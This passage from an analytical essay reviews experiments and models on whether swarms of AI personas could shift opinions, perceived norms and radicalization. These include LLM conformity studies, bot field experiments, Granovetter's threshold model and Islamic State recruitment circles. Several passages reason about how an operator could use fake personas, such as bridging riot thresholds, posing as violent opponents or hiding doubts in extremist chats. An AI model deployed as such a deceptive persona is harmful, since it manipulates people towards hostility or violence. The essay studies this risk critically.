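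Confidence changed in a different pattern. It rose quickly under unanimous opposition. In the diffusion condition it rose later but kept rising, until it was about 0.8 standard deviations higher than in the minority condition. Lee and Lee suggest that watching a group come to agree can feel like watching evidence accumulate, even when there is no new information. Several of the thirty personas in the opening example say that they too had doubts at first, which gives the reader the same impression of people coming to agree.

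Another experiment supports the idea that seeing someone change their mind is persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people talked with a persuading agent while a second agent listened and either accepted its arguments or did not. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second agent was persuaded, and more still if everyone had first taken part in an icebreaker session. The paper concludes that adding agents is not enough and that their roles and behaviour matter. If so, one convincing account of changing one's mind may persuade people more than thirty replies that only say "I agree".

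Lee and Lee had no condition with a single agent, so their experiment cannot show that three agents move people more than one. In their minority condition, two agents sided with the participant and argued against the lone opponent, so it is not a substitute for a single-agent condition. Three opponents also supply more opposing arguments than one, and this extra content may explain some of the majority's advantage on factual questions.

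Lee and Lee's result also seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found more pressure to conform but no extra informational influence. Lee and Lee found that agreement mattered most on factual questions, as it should if people treat it as evidence. However, Song and colleagues asked people whether the agents had influenced them, whereas Lee and Lee tracked how people's opinions changed. People are often poor judges of what changed their minds, so I would trust the tracked opinions more than the self-reports, but neither study can settle the question.

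Written comments from Lee and Lee's participants show how agreement among agents can backfire. When agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, people often inferred coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. In the minority condition, some dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed more independent. Agents that switched sides without explanation also made some participants suspect coordination.

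People seem to notice generic writing even when real people post it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) had 680 Americans hold discussions in groups of five and gave some groups AI writing tools. In those groups, participants suspected 38 to 44 percent of the others of using AI, compared with 14 percent in groups without the tools, and comments drew more dislikes. The participants were real people, not AI personas, and newer models may write less generically. But the result suggests that replies from AI personas have to differ in more than the account name to pass as the views of separate people.

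### AI agents among real people

Real threads usually mix fake accounts with genuine ones. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 that mixed people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random and both described the same abstract shape. Each partner then saw the other's description and a similarity score. Groups gradually settled on a common way of describing the shape.

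A group with three agents agreed more closely than an all-human group did, mostly on human-style descriptions such as "a sitting rabbit". Agreement was weaker with eight or twelve agents. It was strong again with eighteen agents and six people, but that group listed triangles and squares, as the agents did. With eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs.

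People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI. In the group with eighteen agents, this resistance disappeared and even reversed, but people in that group reported less agreement with the final description than people in the group with three agents. This suggests that they conformed without being persuaded.

Only six people were in the group with eighteen agents, so the reversal is weak evidence. The task was also a game of matching a partner, and few people care deeply how a shape is described. The agents had no hidden agenda. They pulled the group toward their own descriptions because their shared training made those descriptions similar from the start, and because they changed them little from round to round. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to hold more firmly to their own wording, the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final description,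 but the group agreed less.

A larger, preregistered experiment placed one AI agent among human peers. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) had 1,265 people rate whether political statements, on subjects such as immigration and inflation, were true. Participants then read three responses and could revise their rating. All three came from other participants in the control group, while in the other group one came from a bot that had the right answer, drew on a database of news articles and adapted its style to the reader. Participants knew only that they might encounter a bot.

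Beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it. About half of those who met the bot said afterwards that a bot had taken part, as did 22 percent of those who had not met one. The larger shift with the bot could be due entirely to its better information, so this is evidence about one well-informed persona and not about a crowd.

After each of three rounds, participants had to choose three of six accounts to follow, and 70 percent followed the bot at least once. This is weak evidence that they preferred the bot, because somebody choosing at random would follow it half the time in any one round. However, 38 percent followed it in all three rounds, which random choice would produce only about one time in eight. People who had encountered the bot also later followed human participants whose views were more accurate. Proma and colleagues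 warn that a malicious bot could use the same influence to spread misinformation. If it also steered people towards others who shared its errors, real people would supply the agreement, and the operator would need fewer personas.

Experiments that hide which participants are artificial are rare. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes one in which people and language models occupied the 25 positions of a grid and saw their neighbours' statements without knowing which neighbours were AI. But the experiment asked participants to revise their answers to reflect what the group they had just seen would accept, so it measured how well they anticipated the group rather than what they came to believe. No published experiment appears to have placed people among several disguised AI personas who agree on a political view and compared them with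 people who read the same arguments from one persona.

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler signal of approval on Reddit users who didn't know they were taking part. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and gave most of the writers a one-dollar award with a short message. The other writers received nothing. The award came either from an account that looked human or from one that called itself a bot. The message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the award was a lottery prize.

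Awards did not make people post more. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to backfire, since recipients wrote less over the next twelve hours than people who received nothing. Praise for moral integrity from a human-looking account was followed by more votes for the recipient's later posts, but this effect disappeared after correcting for the number of comparisons. Many recipients replied by private message, more often when the account looked human.

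These results apply more to the person who wrote the post than to the silent reader. The former soldier's thanks for the poster's courage resemble the award for moral integrity, and one such gesture apparently changes little. Thirty might change more, but Oda and colleagues gave each person only one award. They also excluded political subjects and counted posts and votes, not beliefs. In an earlier and larger Reddit experiment, anonymous awards did increase activity. Oda and colleagues think changes to Reddit's award system may explain the difference, and they also suspect users have become warier of approval that takes little effort to give.

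The researchers had considered having GPT-4 write a public comment to accompany each award, but found it extremely difficult to produce varied comments that could pass for human ones. The persuasive accounts on r/ChangeMyView had managed something similar by choosing the best of many drafts.

### Why simulations without people are weak evidence

Surrounding vulnerable people with extremist personas would be unethical, so researchers have a reason to use language models in their place. Many papers now report how models respond to the opinions of other models, and the results depend heavily on the model. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them and asked for a final answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini changed its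 answer when only a minority did. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert make no claim about how people behave.

Other work gives reasons for the same caution. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models went along with a majority 13.3 percent of the time, rising to 16.7 percent when the majority belonged to the model's own group. It cites an experiment on people in which the same change raised conformity from 32 to 58 percent. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart in a language model, which has no place in a group to lose. Some simulations also instruct agents to conform. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the prompt tells dissenting agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so it isn't surprising that many conform. The conformity rate did not change as the population grew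 from 10 to 40 agents, but this is weak evidence about whether larger crowds sway people.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared models with the people they were imitating. In the study, 391 British adults gave an opinion on three subjects, read three Reddit comments on each and gave their opinion again. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality traits and starting opinion.

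When given participants' real starting opinions, five of the six models showed no consistent lean in either direction, though their predictions of individual people's final opinions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting opinions too, all six failed. They also placed too many people in the middle. Real participants often kept their opinions and tended to move a long way when they changed them, whereas the models changed more often and by less. The models also could not tell which comments people would find convincing.

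These errors are a problem for studying radicalization, because models that drift towards the middle will tend to leave out people who hold extreme views or shift a long way towards them. Pohl and colleagues add that errors accumulate in a simulation with many rounds, because each round starts from slightly less realistic opinions than the last.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of persuasion among AI agents, using four models, five networks and 55 policy statements. In half of the runs, the agent with the most followers argued for a statement for ten rounds. When GPT-4o played all the agents, 53 percent of the others moved noticeably towards the statement and ended up supporting it. In the other half, a second agent argued against the statement, and average opinion stayed close to what the model would have said with no network. Agents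 shifted more after seeing a persuader's posts directly than after seeing its position relayed by other agents.

Taken at face value, this result would suggest that one opposing voice can undo much of a persuader's effect, and that peers who pass on a message add to its influence, but less than the source does. The first point fits Asch's finding that a single ally helps people resist a majority. But the simulated agents got their starting opinions from a formula based on their position in the network, not from real people, and Pohl and colleagues found that models fail without real starting opinions. The agents that relayed the message had also been persuaded themselves, whereas personas in a manufactured crowd only pretend to have been. I would treat the result as a hypothesis to test on people.

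### Size, duration and subject matter

An experiment needs about 400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which would still matter if it applied to millions of readers. Song and colleagues had about 30 per group, and Lee and Lee about 42. Experiments this small reliably detect only large effects, and when they find a significant effect they tend to exaggerate its size. The experiment with more than a thousand participants used only one bot. So far, the evidence that extra AI voices persuade people when the arguments stay the same comes mainly from one small study, which found the effect on one of two topics.

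All of these experiments on opinion were also short. The conversations in Song's experiment lasted 24 minutes on average, and Lee and Lee's whole session took about half an hour. Neither study measured opinions again a month later, when the effect of a single chatbot has usually shrunk by more than half. The effect of pressure to agree might fade faster once the group is gone, or it might last if people talk to the group every evening.

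Longer studies are possible but hard to run. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) draws on an experiment that recruited 225 Americans to a purpose-built social media platform where bots ran influence campaigns. Only 86 actively used it, 32 of them every day. The paper examines how well people and software detect bots, not whether the bots changed anyone's mind.

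The participants were paid volunteers, mostly from Western countries. Those in Lee and Lee's experiment were 49 on average, while extremist groups often target people in their teens and twenties. Song and colleagues found that younger adults changed their opinions more when they met three agents, but their study excluded anyone under 18. None of the researchers selected participants for loneliness, grievance or a need to belong.

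None of the experiments used extremist material. Their topics were self-driving cars, video games, abstract shapes and whether statements about inflation were true. A crowd could have less influence when it makes extremist claims, because most people have strong reasons to reject them and might resent thirty strangers who all endorse violence. But it could have more influence on people who already feel wronged, because they have a motive to believe that the strangers are real.

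## Perceived norms and the threshold for acting

A crowd can change what people say and do without changing their beliefs, by making a view they already hold seem safe to express. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of). Thirty approving replies to a post convey both, since thirty people seem to talk this way and nobody seems to mind.

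### Saying in public what people think in private

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested this on 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. In the 2016 election, Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton had won the county, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that Trump had won locally and others that Clinton had. They then offered all participants a dollar to authorize a donation, at no cost to them, to an anti-immigration organization, and quoted its founder's view that European-American culture needed a European-American majority to survive.

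Half the participants learned that their choice would stay anonymous. The others had reason to think that people from their area would see it with their name attached.

| Share who authorized the donation | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton had won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump had won | 31% | 33% |

News of Trump's win made no difference to private donations, but it removed the reluctance to donate in public. People who heard that Trump had won also guessed that 50.1 percent of Pittsburgh voters held anti-immigrant views, compared with 42.6 percent among those who heard that Clinton had won. Bursztyn and colleagues asked for these guesses after the donation, when donors may have wanted to believe that others shared their views, so the guesses are less reliable evidence than the donations.

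The table alone doesn't show whether Trump's win lifted a stigma or Clinton's win imposed one. An earlier experiment around the 2016 election suggests that Trump's win lifted one. Another experiment varied how common people thought anti-Muslim views were in their area, without mentioning an election, and the pattern was similar. This second experiment is closer to a simulated crowd, which also changes how common people think a view is.

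Perceived norms also affected onlookers. The researchers asked 1,830 Democrats to split two dollars with someone who had donated to the organization. They gave more if he had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won, presumably because he might only have been going along with his neighbours. If onlookers also believe a simulated crowd is real, the crowd could lower both the penalty a speaker expects for an extreme remark and the actual penalty.

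An election result is much better evidence of what the neighbours think than posts from thirty strangers on a forum. Participants also feared exposure under their own names, whereas someone who posts under a pseudonym has less to fear, so a crowd can reduce his fear less. The effect might be larger when he repeats the claim at work, but his colleagues haven't seen the thread, and their reaction could quickly correct his impression of what others think.

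Private views may also change. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people who hear a view more often may eventually adopt it. *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice* supports this with a survey of 1,007 adults and a laboratory experiment, in which frequent exposure to hate speech made people less sensitive to it and more prejudiced.

### Hostile comments in a thread

In *Normative change and culture of hate*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) studied a situation closer to the thirty replies. They had 180 German residents comment in an online forum on nine pictures about subjects such as refugees and gay rights. Each picture already had comments the researchers had chosen. One group saw two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments, and another saw only the friendly and neutral ones.

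When participants saw hostile comments, 5.9 percent of the comments they wrote were clearly hostile, compared with 1.0 percent when they saw none. Of the 47 participants who saw hostile comments, 11 wrote at least one themselves, compared with 3 of the 46 who saw none. Two hostile comments in a thread of six were enough to weaken the norm against hostility, so an operator wouldn't need to post many.

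The numbers are small. A third group saw only friendly comments, which should signal the strongest norm against hostility, yet 4.1 percent of its comments were hostile, not significantly fewer than in the first group. The hostile comments that some participants saw also gave them wording and arguments to copy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the perceived norm.

In a fourth group, other users objected to the hostile comments, for instance by calling them prejudiced. This had no significant effect, and 4.4 percent of the comments were still hostile. However, according to *Sanctioning hate* (2023), people who had seen somebody object to hate speech were more likely to object themselves, so a real dissenter in the thread might lead others to object.

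Timing could also matter. In *The breakdown of antiracist norms*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2020) argue that social norms can contain the hostility towards minorities that terrorist attacks often set off online. If they are right, a crowd of AI personas that appears the day after an attack would be challenging a norm already under strain.

### Beliefs about who supports violence

Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, asked Democrats and Republicans how much they supported political violence and how much they thought the other party did. Both parties overestimated the other's support by similar amounts, from 245 to 442 percent. More in Common's *From Our Archives* (2026) reports that Americans still tend to overestimate their opponents' support for violence.

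The researchers then showed some participants their own guess beside the true figure. These participants expressed less support for violence, and less willingness to take part in it, than a control group. The correction had the largest effect on those whose guesses had been furthest off. Mernyk and colleagues questioned one group again a month later, and the effect had lasted. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a similar experiment in Israel, where Jews and Arabs who learned that most of the other group opposed violence became more opposed to it themselves.

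Later work casts doubt on how robust this result is. Druckman (2023), a co-author of the original paper, found in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* that such corrections had no effect when people also saw competing information. In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) followed 9,810 people and found that their views of the other party varied widely over time. In experiments with 2,846 people, the researchers found that corrections had no consistent effect on support for violence, though the corrections they tested concerned opponents' demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices.

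If correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about how violent their opponents are makes them less violent, creating such beliefs might make them more violent. To do this, an operator would need personas that pose as those opponents and threaten violence. Dias and colleagues' findings suggest that a single false impression would soon fade, but an operator can renew it every day.

The thirty replies seem to come from the reader's own side, and that may matter more. You and Lee (2024), writing in PNAS Nexus, reanalysed data from 702 of Mernyk's participants. People's estimates of their own party's support for violence explained 52 percent of the variation in their personal support for it. Their estimates of the other party's support explained none of the variation when the analysis included both estimates.

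This is a correlation from a single survey, and people who favour violence may assume that their friends do too. You and Lee also ran a pilot experiment in which correcting Republicans' beliefs about their own side made them less hostile to Democrats, but it measured dislike, not support for violence. Mernyk and colleagues focused on beliefs about the other party, partly because people judged their own side more accurately, which left little to correct. But the more accurate people's beliefs about their own side are, the more room a deceiver has to distort them.

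### One fake rioter

When people wait for others to act before acting themselves, a few fake participants can in principle have a very large effect. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

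Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters.

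If this second crowd also contains one fake rioter, the first person and the fake make two rioters, so both people with threshold 2 join. Those four bring in the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and the chain continues until all 100 real people are rioting.

In symbols, let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower, n the number of real people already acting, and k the number of fakes. At each step, the number acting becomes F(n + k), and the riot stops growing when

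F(n + k) = n

Without a fake, F(1) = 1, so the riot ends at once. Adding one fake raises n from 1 to 3 to 5 and so on up to 100.

A wider gap between thresholds takes more fake rioters to bridge. If the nine people with thresholds of 1 to 9 each had a threshold of ten instead, eight fake rioters would draw in no one, but a ninth would set off everyone. A second gap further along would stop the riot there unless there were enough fakes to bridge that one too.

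Real thresholds are unlikely to line up so neatly, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the riot grows slowly to about six people, then jumps to nearly everyone at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Fakes can cause the same jump. At a standard deviation of 10, three fakes produce about three real rioters, and a fourth brings in almost the whole crowd. At a standard deviation of 5, the jump takes 13 fakes.

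A fake participant is especially useful as the first to act. Suppose 100 people gather at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. Granovetter calculates that in about half of such crowds, at most one person riots, often because nobody present is willing to start. By the same reasoning, one fake participant who always starts would cut the share of crowds in which at most one real person riots from about 51 to 23 percent.

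### Why the example flatters the fakes

The arithmetic depends on thresholds that nobody knows. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, by three economists who ran a large laboratory test of threshold models, says that historical data don't allow researchers to find models that can predict such tipping. In Granovetter's examples, most extra fakes change very little but one sets off a cascade, and an operator can't tell whether a community is one fake or fifty away from that point.

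People also don't count everyone equally. Granovetter gives the example of a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has, and who counts a friend as two strangers. Suppose 48 of 100 people are rioting, including 15 of his 20 friends. If he counted everyone equally, he wouldn't join, but with friends counted twice the share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he does. Fake personas are strangers, so a few real friends who stay out can outweigh a larger number of them. When Granovetter added friendships to the chain of 100, it usually broke, and the most common result was a single rioter.

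The largest problem is that every action has its own threshold. Someone might post a slur after seeing two others do it but never commit violence, no matter how many people cheered. Granovetter allows for this by giving people who would never join a threshold of 100 percent. In the survey experiment *Mind the Gap*, about 19 percent of Americans said political violence could be justified, and very few of them will ever commit any.

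A rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows, because the police can't catch everyone. AI personas don't provide that protection, since thirty replies on a forum don't make an attacker any less likely to go to prison. The replies can only change how much approval he expects and, if he misunderstands his situation, how safe he feels. The riot model therefore fits posting much better than it fits an attack, because posting carries little risk and approval is a large part of the reward. Posting can still matter for recruitment, because if a few fake personas prompt real people to post, the next newcomer will meet a crowd that is partly genuine.

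### The 25 percent tipping point

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) estimated how large a determined minority has to be to change a social convention. They put 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software randomly paired people within a group and showed both the same picture of a face. The pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group quickly settled on one name.

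The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. When confederates were less than 25 percent of the group, an average of 6 percent of the other people were using the new name at the end. When they were 25 to 31 percent, most of the others switched, and in one case a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The game was a poor model of ideology, so it doesn't establish that an operator needs to control a quarter of a community. Players had no attachment to the names and earned money for matching whoever they met, so they gained by switching once enough partners used the new name. Believing that a minority group deserves violence brings no comparable reward, and someone may lose a job or a marriage over it. Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent is not a universal figure. They calculate that only a slightly larger minority would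 be needed to change people who favoured the old convention, but that calculation applies to a mild bias, not a moral conviction.

Each confederate in the game also met one person per round, like everyone else, so a quarter of the group supplied about a quarter of the encounters. An AI persona on a forum, by contrast, can reply to every post within minutes, so ten personas among a thousand users might write half of what a newcomer reads. People in the game had no information about the size of their group and learned about the group only from the partners they met, which is roughly a newcomer's position. What a newcomer encounters may therefore matter more than the share of accounts that are fake.

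In a small private chat, an operator could reach even the original figure of a quarter, for example with ten personas in a chat of forty. Centola and colleagues mention covert government commenters in China as a setting where their findings might apply, but they didn't test them there.

### Falling silent

A crowd can also quiet the people who disagree with it. In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people watch which opinions seem to be gaining ground and fall silent when they believe they are outnumbered. Their silence makes the other side look larger, so more people fall silent, a process she called the spiral of silence.

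*Are social bots a real threat?* (2019) simulated the process in a social network. In a highly polarized network, bots making up 2 to 4 percent of the participants could tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position and on how closely connected the network was. That is far below Centola's 25 percent, but his confederates had to make people give up a convention that everyone was following. In a polarized network, the two sides are already close to balance, so the bots only have to make one of them look slightly weaker.

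People in most places are far from evenly split on violence against a minority, so we can infer little from the low figure about turning a whole town toward violence. The figure might apply inside a community already divided on the question, where the moderates could be the ones who stop speaking up.

Another simulation suggests that bots may matter even when few people see them. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs asked why bots' messages spread quickly even though bots have little direct contact with people. In their model, bots with weak direct contact could still spread falsehoods through the network. Both simulations depend on the rules that researchers gave the simulated people, and neither can show that real people follow those rules.

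Evidence from real users is mixed. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) compared people who had interacted with bots in online discussion of the 2019 Extinction Rebellion climate protests with similar people who had not. Those who had interacted with bots became more negative afterwards, but they didn't withdraw from the discussion, which the spiral of silence predicts they would. Activists are probably the least likely people to fall silent, though, and the study couldn't show how bots affected half-interested readers who never posted.

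### Extremists who are proud to be few

All of this seems to assume that people want to be in the majority, but many extremists don't. They may see themselves as a vanguard and treat the majority's disapproval as proof that they understand something most people don't. Seeing many ordinary people agree could even make the cause less attractive to someone like that.

Whose approval counts depends on how far someone has already radicalized. The reader of the thirty replies still has neighbours and colleagues whose opinion could hold him back, so a crowd meant to get him to speak up has to look like them. This is presumably why it includes a nurse and several people his own age. A man who has cut himself off from his neighbours and spends his evenings in a closed chat no longer cares what they think. For him, the crowd need only look like loyal members of the movement, and it can openly admit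 to being outnumbered. This fits You and Lee's finding that what mattered was what people believed about their own side.

A minority can also attract people by appearing to grow. *Partisans Underestimate and are Influenced by In-and-Out-Party Dynamic Norms*, a 2025 preprint, notes that people are more willing to adopt an unusual view when they hear it's becoming more common. Researchers have used this to promote agreement between parties, for example by telling people that support for helping the poor was rising in both parties. The personas who claim to have got over their doubts suggest similar growth, but nobody appears to have tested the effect with an extremist cause.

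Inside such a group, the personas might do most harm by hiding other people's doubts. In what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a view but think that the others accept it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite the example of White Americans in 1968, most of whom substantially overestimated how many other Whites supported segregation. Members of an extremist chat could be in the same position, each privately unsure about violence but assuming that the rest are committed. Ten personas that never express doubt would make it harder for anyone to be the first to admit it.

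## Belonging, personal ties and joining a group

A member of an extremist chat may hide his doubts because he is afraid of losing his friends there. Friends often bring a recruit into a movement, sometimes before he believes in its cause. AI personas can therefore recruit someone only if they can stand in for friends or lead him to real ones.

### Friends and converts

In a classic study published in 1965, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark described how a small American religious sect that expected the end of the world gained its first converts in the early 1960s. People converted after forming close bonds with members, usually when they had few strong ties to outsiders who might have objected. Some converts professed the faith but did little for it until intensive daily contact with other members made them active. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist who had worked for the CIA, later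 found a similar pattern among jihadists. Many of the men he studied had joined with friends, and others had followed a relative.

Both accounts are mostly about people who joined, so researchers also need to know how many people had friends in the movement but didn't join. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies from democratic countries that compared more and less radical people.

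| | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Friends who support or take part in deviance, including extremism | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Contact with extremists on social media | No estimate | 0.31 |
| Exposure to radical media | 0.26 | No estimate |
| Radical relatives | No estimate | 0.18 |
| Weak attachment to society | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Few social contacts | 0.16 | No estimate |

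Radical media had a stronger relation with attitudes than deviant friends did, but friends seem to matter slightly more for behaviour. The later media review by Wolfowicz and colleagues put the correlation between coming across radical material online and radical behaviour at 0.23, compared with 0.30 for deviant friends. Lofland and Stark's account would predict this, since their converts needed company mainly to move from professing a belief to acting on it. But the estimate for friends rests on only four results, with an uncertainty range of 0.13 to 0.46, so there may be no difference between friends and media.

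Several other factors had stronger correlations with radical behaviour than friends did, including a criminal record (0.35), recent job loss (0.37) and time in prison (0.63). Personas can't cause any of these, though an operator might look for people with such histories.

The figure of 0.31 for contact on social media is the most relevant to personas, because it suggests that a tie can matter without being face to face. But it comes from only two results, and people who have already turned to violence have reasons to look for others like them online.

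### Online, offline and mixed pathways

If online ties work as well as face-to-face ones, terrorists should increasingly do without meeting in person. Sageman believed by 2008 that online radicalization had replaced the face-to-face kind. Researchers have since checked this claim against the records of several hundred terrorists.

In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues (2017) studied 223 people active in the United Kingdom since 1990 who had been convicted of terrorism or had died committing it. There was evidence that 61 percent had engaged in online activity connected with their radicalization or plans, and 29 percent had communicated online with other radicals. Those who had communicated online with other radicals had nearly four times the odds of also having dealt with nonviolent sympathizers in person. Gill and colleagues conclude that dividing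 terrorists into online and offline cases may be a mistake, because plotters regularly operate both online and offline.

Part of that link could come from the sources, which were mostly press reports. When a report didn't mention a behaviour, the researchers recorded it as absent. A heavily covered case will therefore show more online contacts and more meetings than an obscure one, even if the two people behaved identically.

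Whittaker (2021), in *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, also used court documents and found much the same among 231 people who acted for Islamic State. The internet played a part in 92 percent of cases, and more than four-fifths had talked online with people who shared their views. But he found little reason to think that these contacts were replacing meetings in person. Nearly half of the sample belonged to a group of three or more, and 23 percent had a relative with radical views. In one study he cites, people watched propaganda online, discussed it with friends in person and then went back to watch more.

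The British prison service has the most detailed records. For *The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (2022), Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall read assessments that psychologists and probation officers had written about convicted extremists in England and Wales, usually after interviewing them. They sorted 437 people by whether they had radicalized mainly online, mainly offline or through both.

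The internet had influenced 8 percent of those sentenced before 2007, 79 percent of those sentenced from 2013 to 2015 and 92 percent of those sentenced from 2019 to 2021. In the last period, the largest group had radicalized mainly online. Kenyon and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that the online and offline worlds are inseparable. But that period includes only 64 people, and part of it fell during the pandemic. British adults also more than doubled their time online between 2007 and 2020, so some rise was to be expected.

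The three groups differed in how committed and how dangerous they were.

| | Mainly online | Both | Mainly offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with a group or cause | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Intent to commit extremist offences | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Capability to commit them | Lowest | In between | Highest |
| Attackers' plots that reached the execution stage | 29% | 39% | 66% |
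| Attackers' plots that succeeded | 18% | 22% | 58% |
| Later convicted of another terrorism offence | 3% | 10% | 2% |

*Exploring the role of the Internet in radicalisation and offending* (2021), an earlier study by the same researchers, also found low engagement and intent in its online group, but that group had only 29 people, compared with 108 in the later study.

The gap in successful attacks is weaker evidence than it appears. Only about 17 people in the online group were attackers, so 18 percent is three plots. All of them planned to use a bomb, a blade or a vehicle, whereas more than a quarter of the attackers who radicalized offline planned an unarmed assault or criminal damage, which are much easier to carry out. Still, a study of 439 jihadist attackers in eight Western countries, which Kenyon and colleagues cite, also found that those who radicalized mostly offline were more likely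 to complete their attacks.

Selection matters too, because sharing terrorist material is a crime in Britain and leaves a public record. Among those who had radicalized mainly online, 42 had been convicted of spreading such material or encouraging terrorism, and 18 of possessing it. Police can catch these people even if they have never been involved with a group, which lowers the average commitment of everyone who radicalized online. Committed people may also seek out meetings, which would make attendance a result of their commitment as well as a cause.

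People who radicalize online also aren't necessarily alone. Interacting with other extremists online was one of the activities that best distinguished the online group from the offline one. Someone who spends his evenings in a neo-Nazi forum has company, but he usually can't check who the other members are. The prison data therefore suggest a plausible way for a simulated crowd to contribute to radicalization. They also suggest that people whose extremist contacts stay online are, on average, the least committed and the least capable.

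### The attentive few

Islamic State supporters ran the closest human equivalent of a simulated crowd. J. M. Berger's *Tailored Online Interventions* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2015) describes their approach, drawing on about 1,600 monitored Twitter accounts and on criminal cases. Berger argues that propaganda alone does not fully radicalize most people. When someone showed interest, a few supporters gave him constant attention, encouraged him to distrust outsiders and continued the conversation in private. Eventually they urged him to act for the cause, most often by emigrating to the group's territory.

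These circles were small. Once an exchange had gone beyond first contact, it usually included at least one person with formal ties to Islamic State, and often four or five. Many members posted 50 or 60 messages a day, and a few sometimes posted more than 250, so a newcomer could find somebody to talk to at any hour. A recruiter would need only a handful of AI personas to copy this, provided they remembered the newcomer and were always available. Schroeder and colleagues attribute both abilities to a swarm.

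Nobody knows how well the attention worked. Berger counted at least 60 arrests in the United States for crimes in support of Islamic State in the first part of 2015, and social media played some part in almost every American case. He estimated that about 2,000 accounts were supporting the group mainly in English, and noted that most people who post such messages never act. People who enjoyed the attention for a few weeks and then lost interest don't appear in court records, so nobody can calculate a success rate or compare it with that of propaganda alone.

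The members of these circles were also real people. Some were foreign fighters writing from Syria, and a recruit who emigrated could meet them. Because the circles introduced recruits to an existing movement, evidence that they worked would not show that circles of AI personas would work as well.

The best evidence that fake supporters of a group can pass for real ones comes from impostors and the police. In May 2015, two gunmen attacked a contest in Garland, Texas, for drawings of the Prophet Muhammad. One of them, Elton Simpson, had been in touch with many Islamic State supporters. Two days before the attack, a user in his network publicly urged people in Texas to attack the contest. Berger reports that this user was an American who had convincingly posed as a supporter of the group and was later arrested. The case shows that a fake supporter could fool experienced observers, but not that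 his message influenced Simpson, who had been hearing similar things from genuine supporters.

American investigators routinely have undercover agents and informants pose as fellow believers. Whittaker reasonably counted conversations with them as contact with like-minded people, because he wanted to know whom the suspects thought they were talking to. Some of the networks in his data were therefore partly staged, and some people who wanted to help Islamic State accepted fake comrades as real. However, investigators choose people who already seem interested, and undercover agents are skilled humans who can turn up in person. Their success is better evidence of how to keep a sympathizer's trust than of how to turn someone into a sympathizer.

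### Loneliness and artificial company

An attentive group offers company as well as ideology, which may attract people who have been rejected elsewhere. In experiments published in 2018, the psychologists Andrew Hales and Kipling Williams found that people who had just been ostracized were more open to extreme groups than people who had not. Michaela Pfundmair's experiments have also linked exclusion to more radical attitudes.

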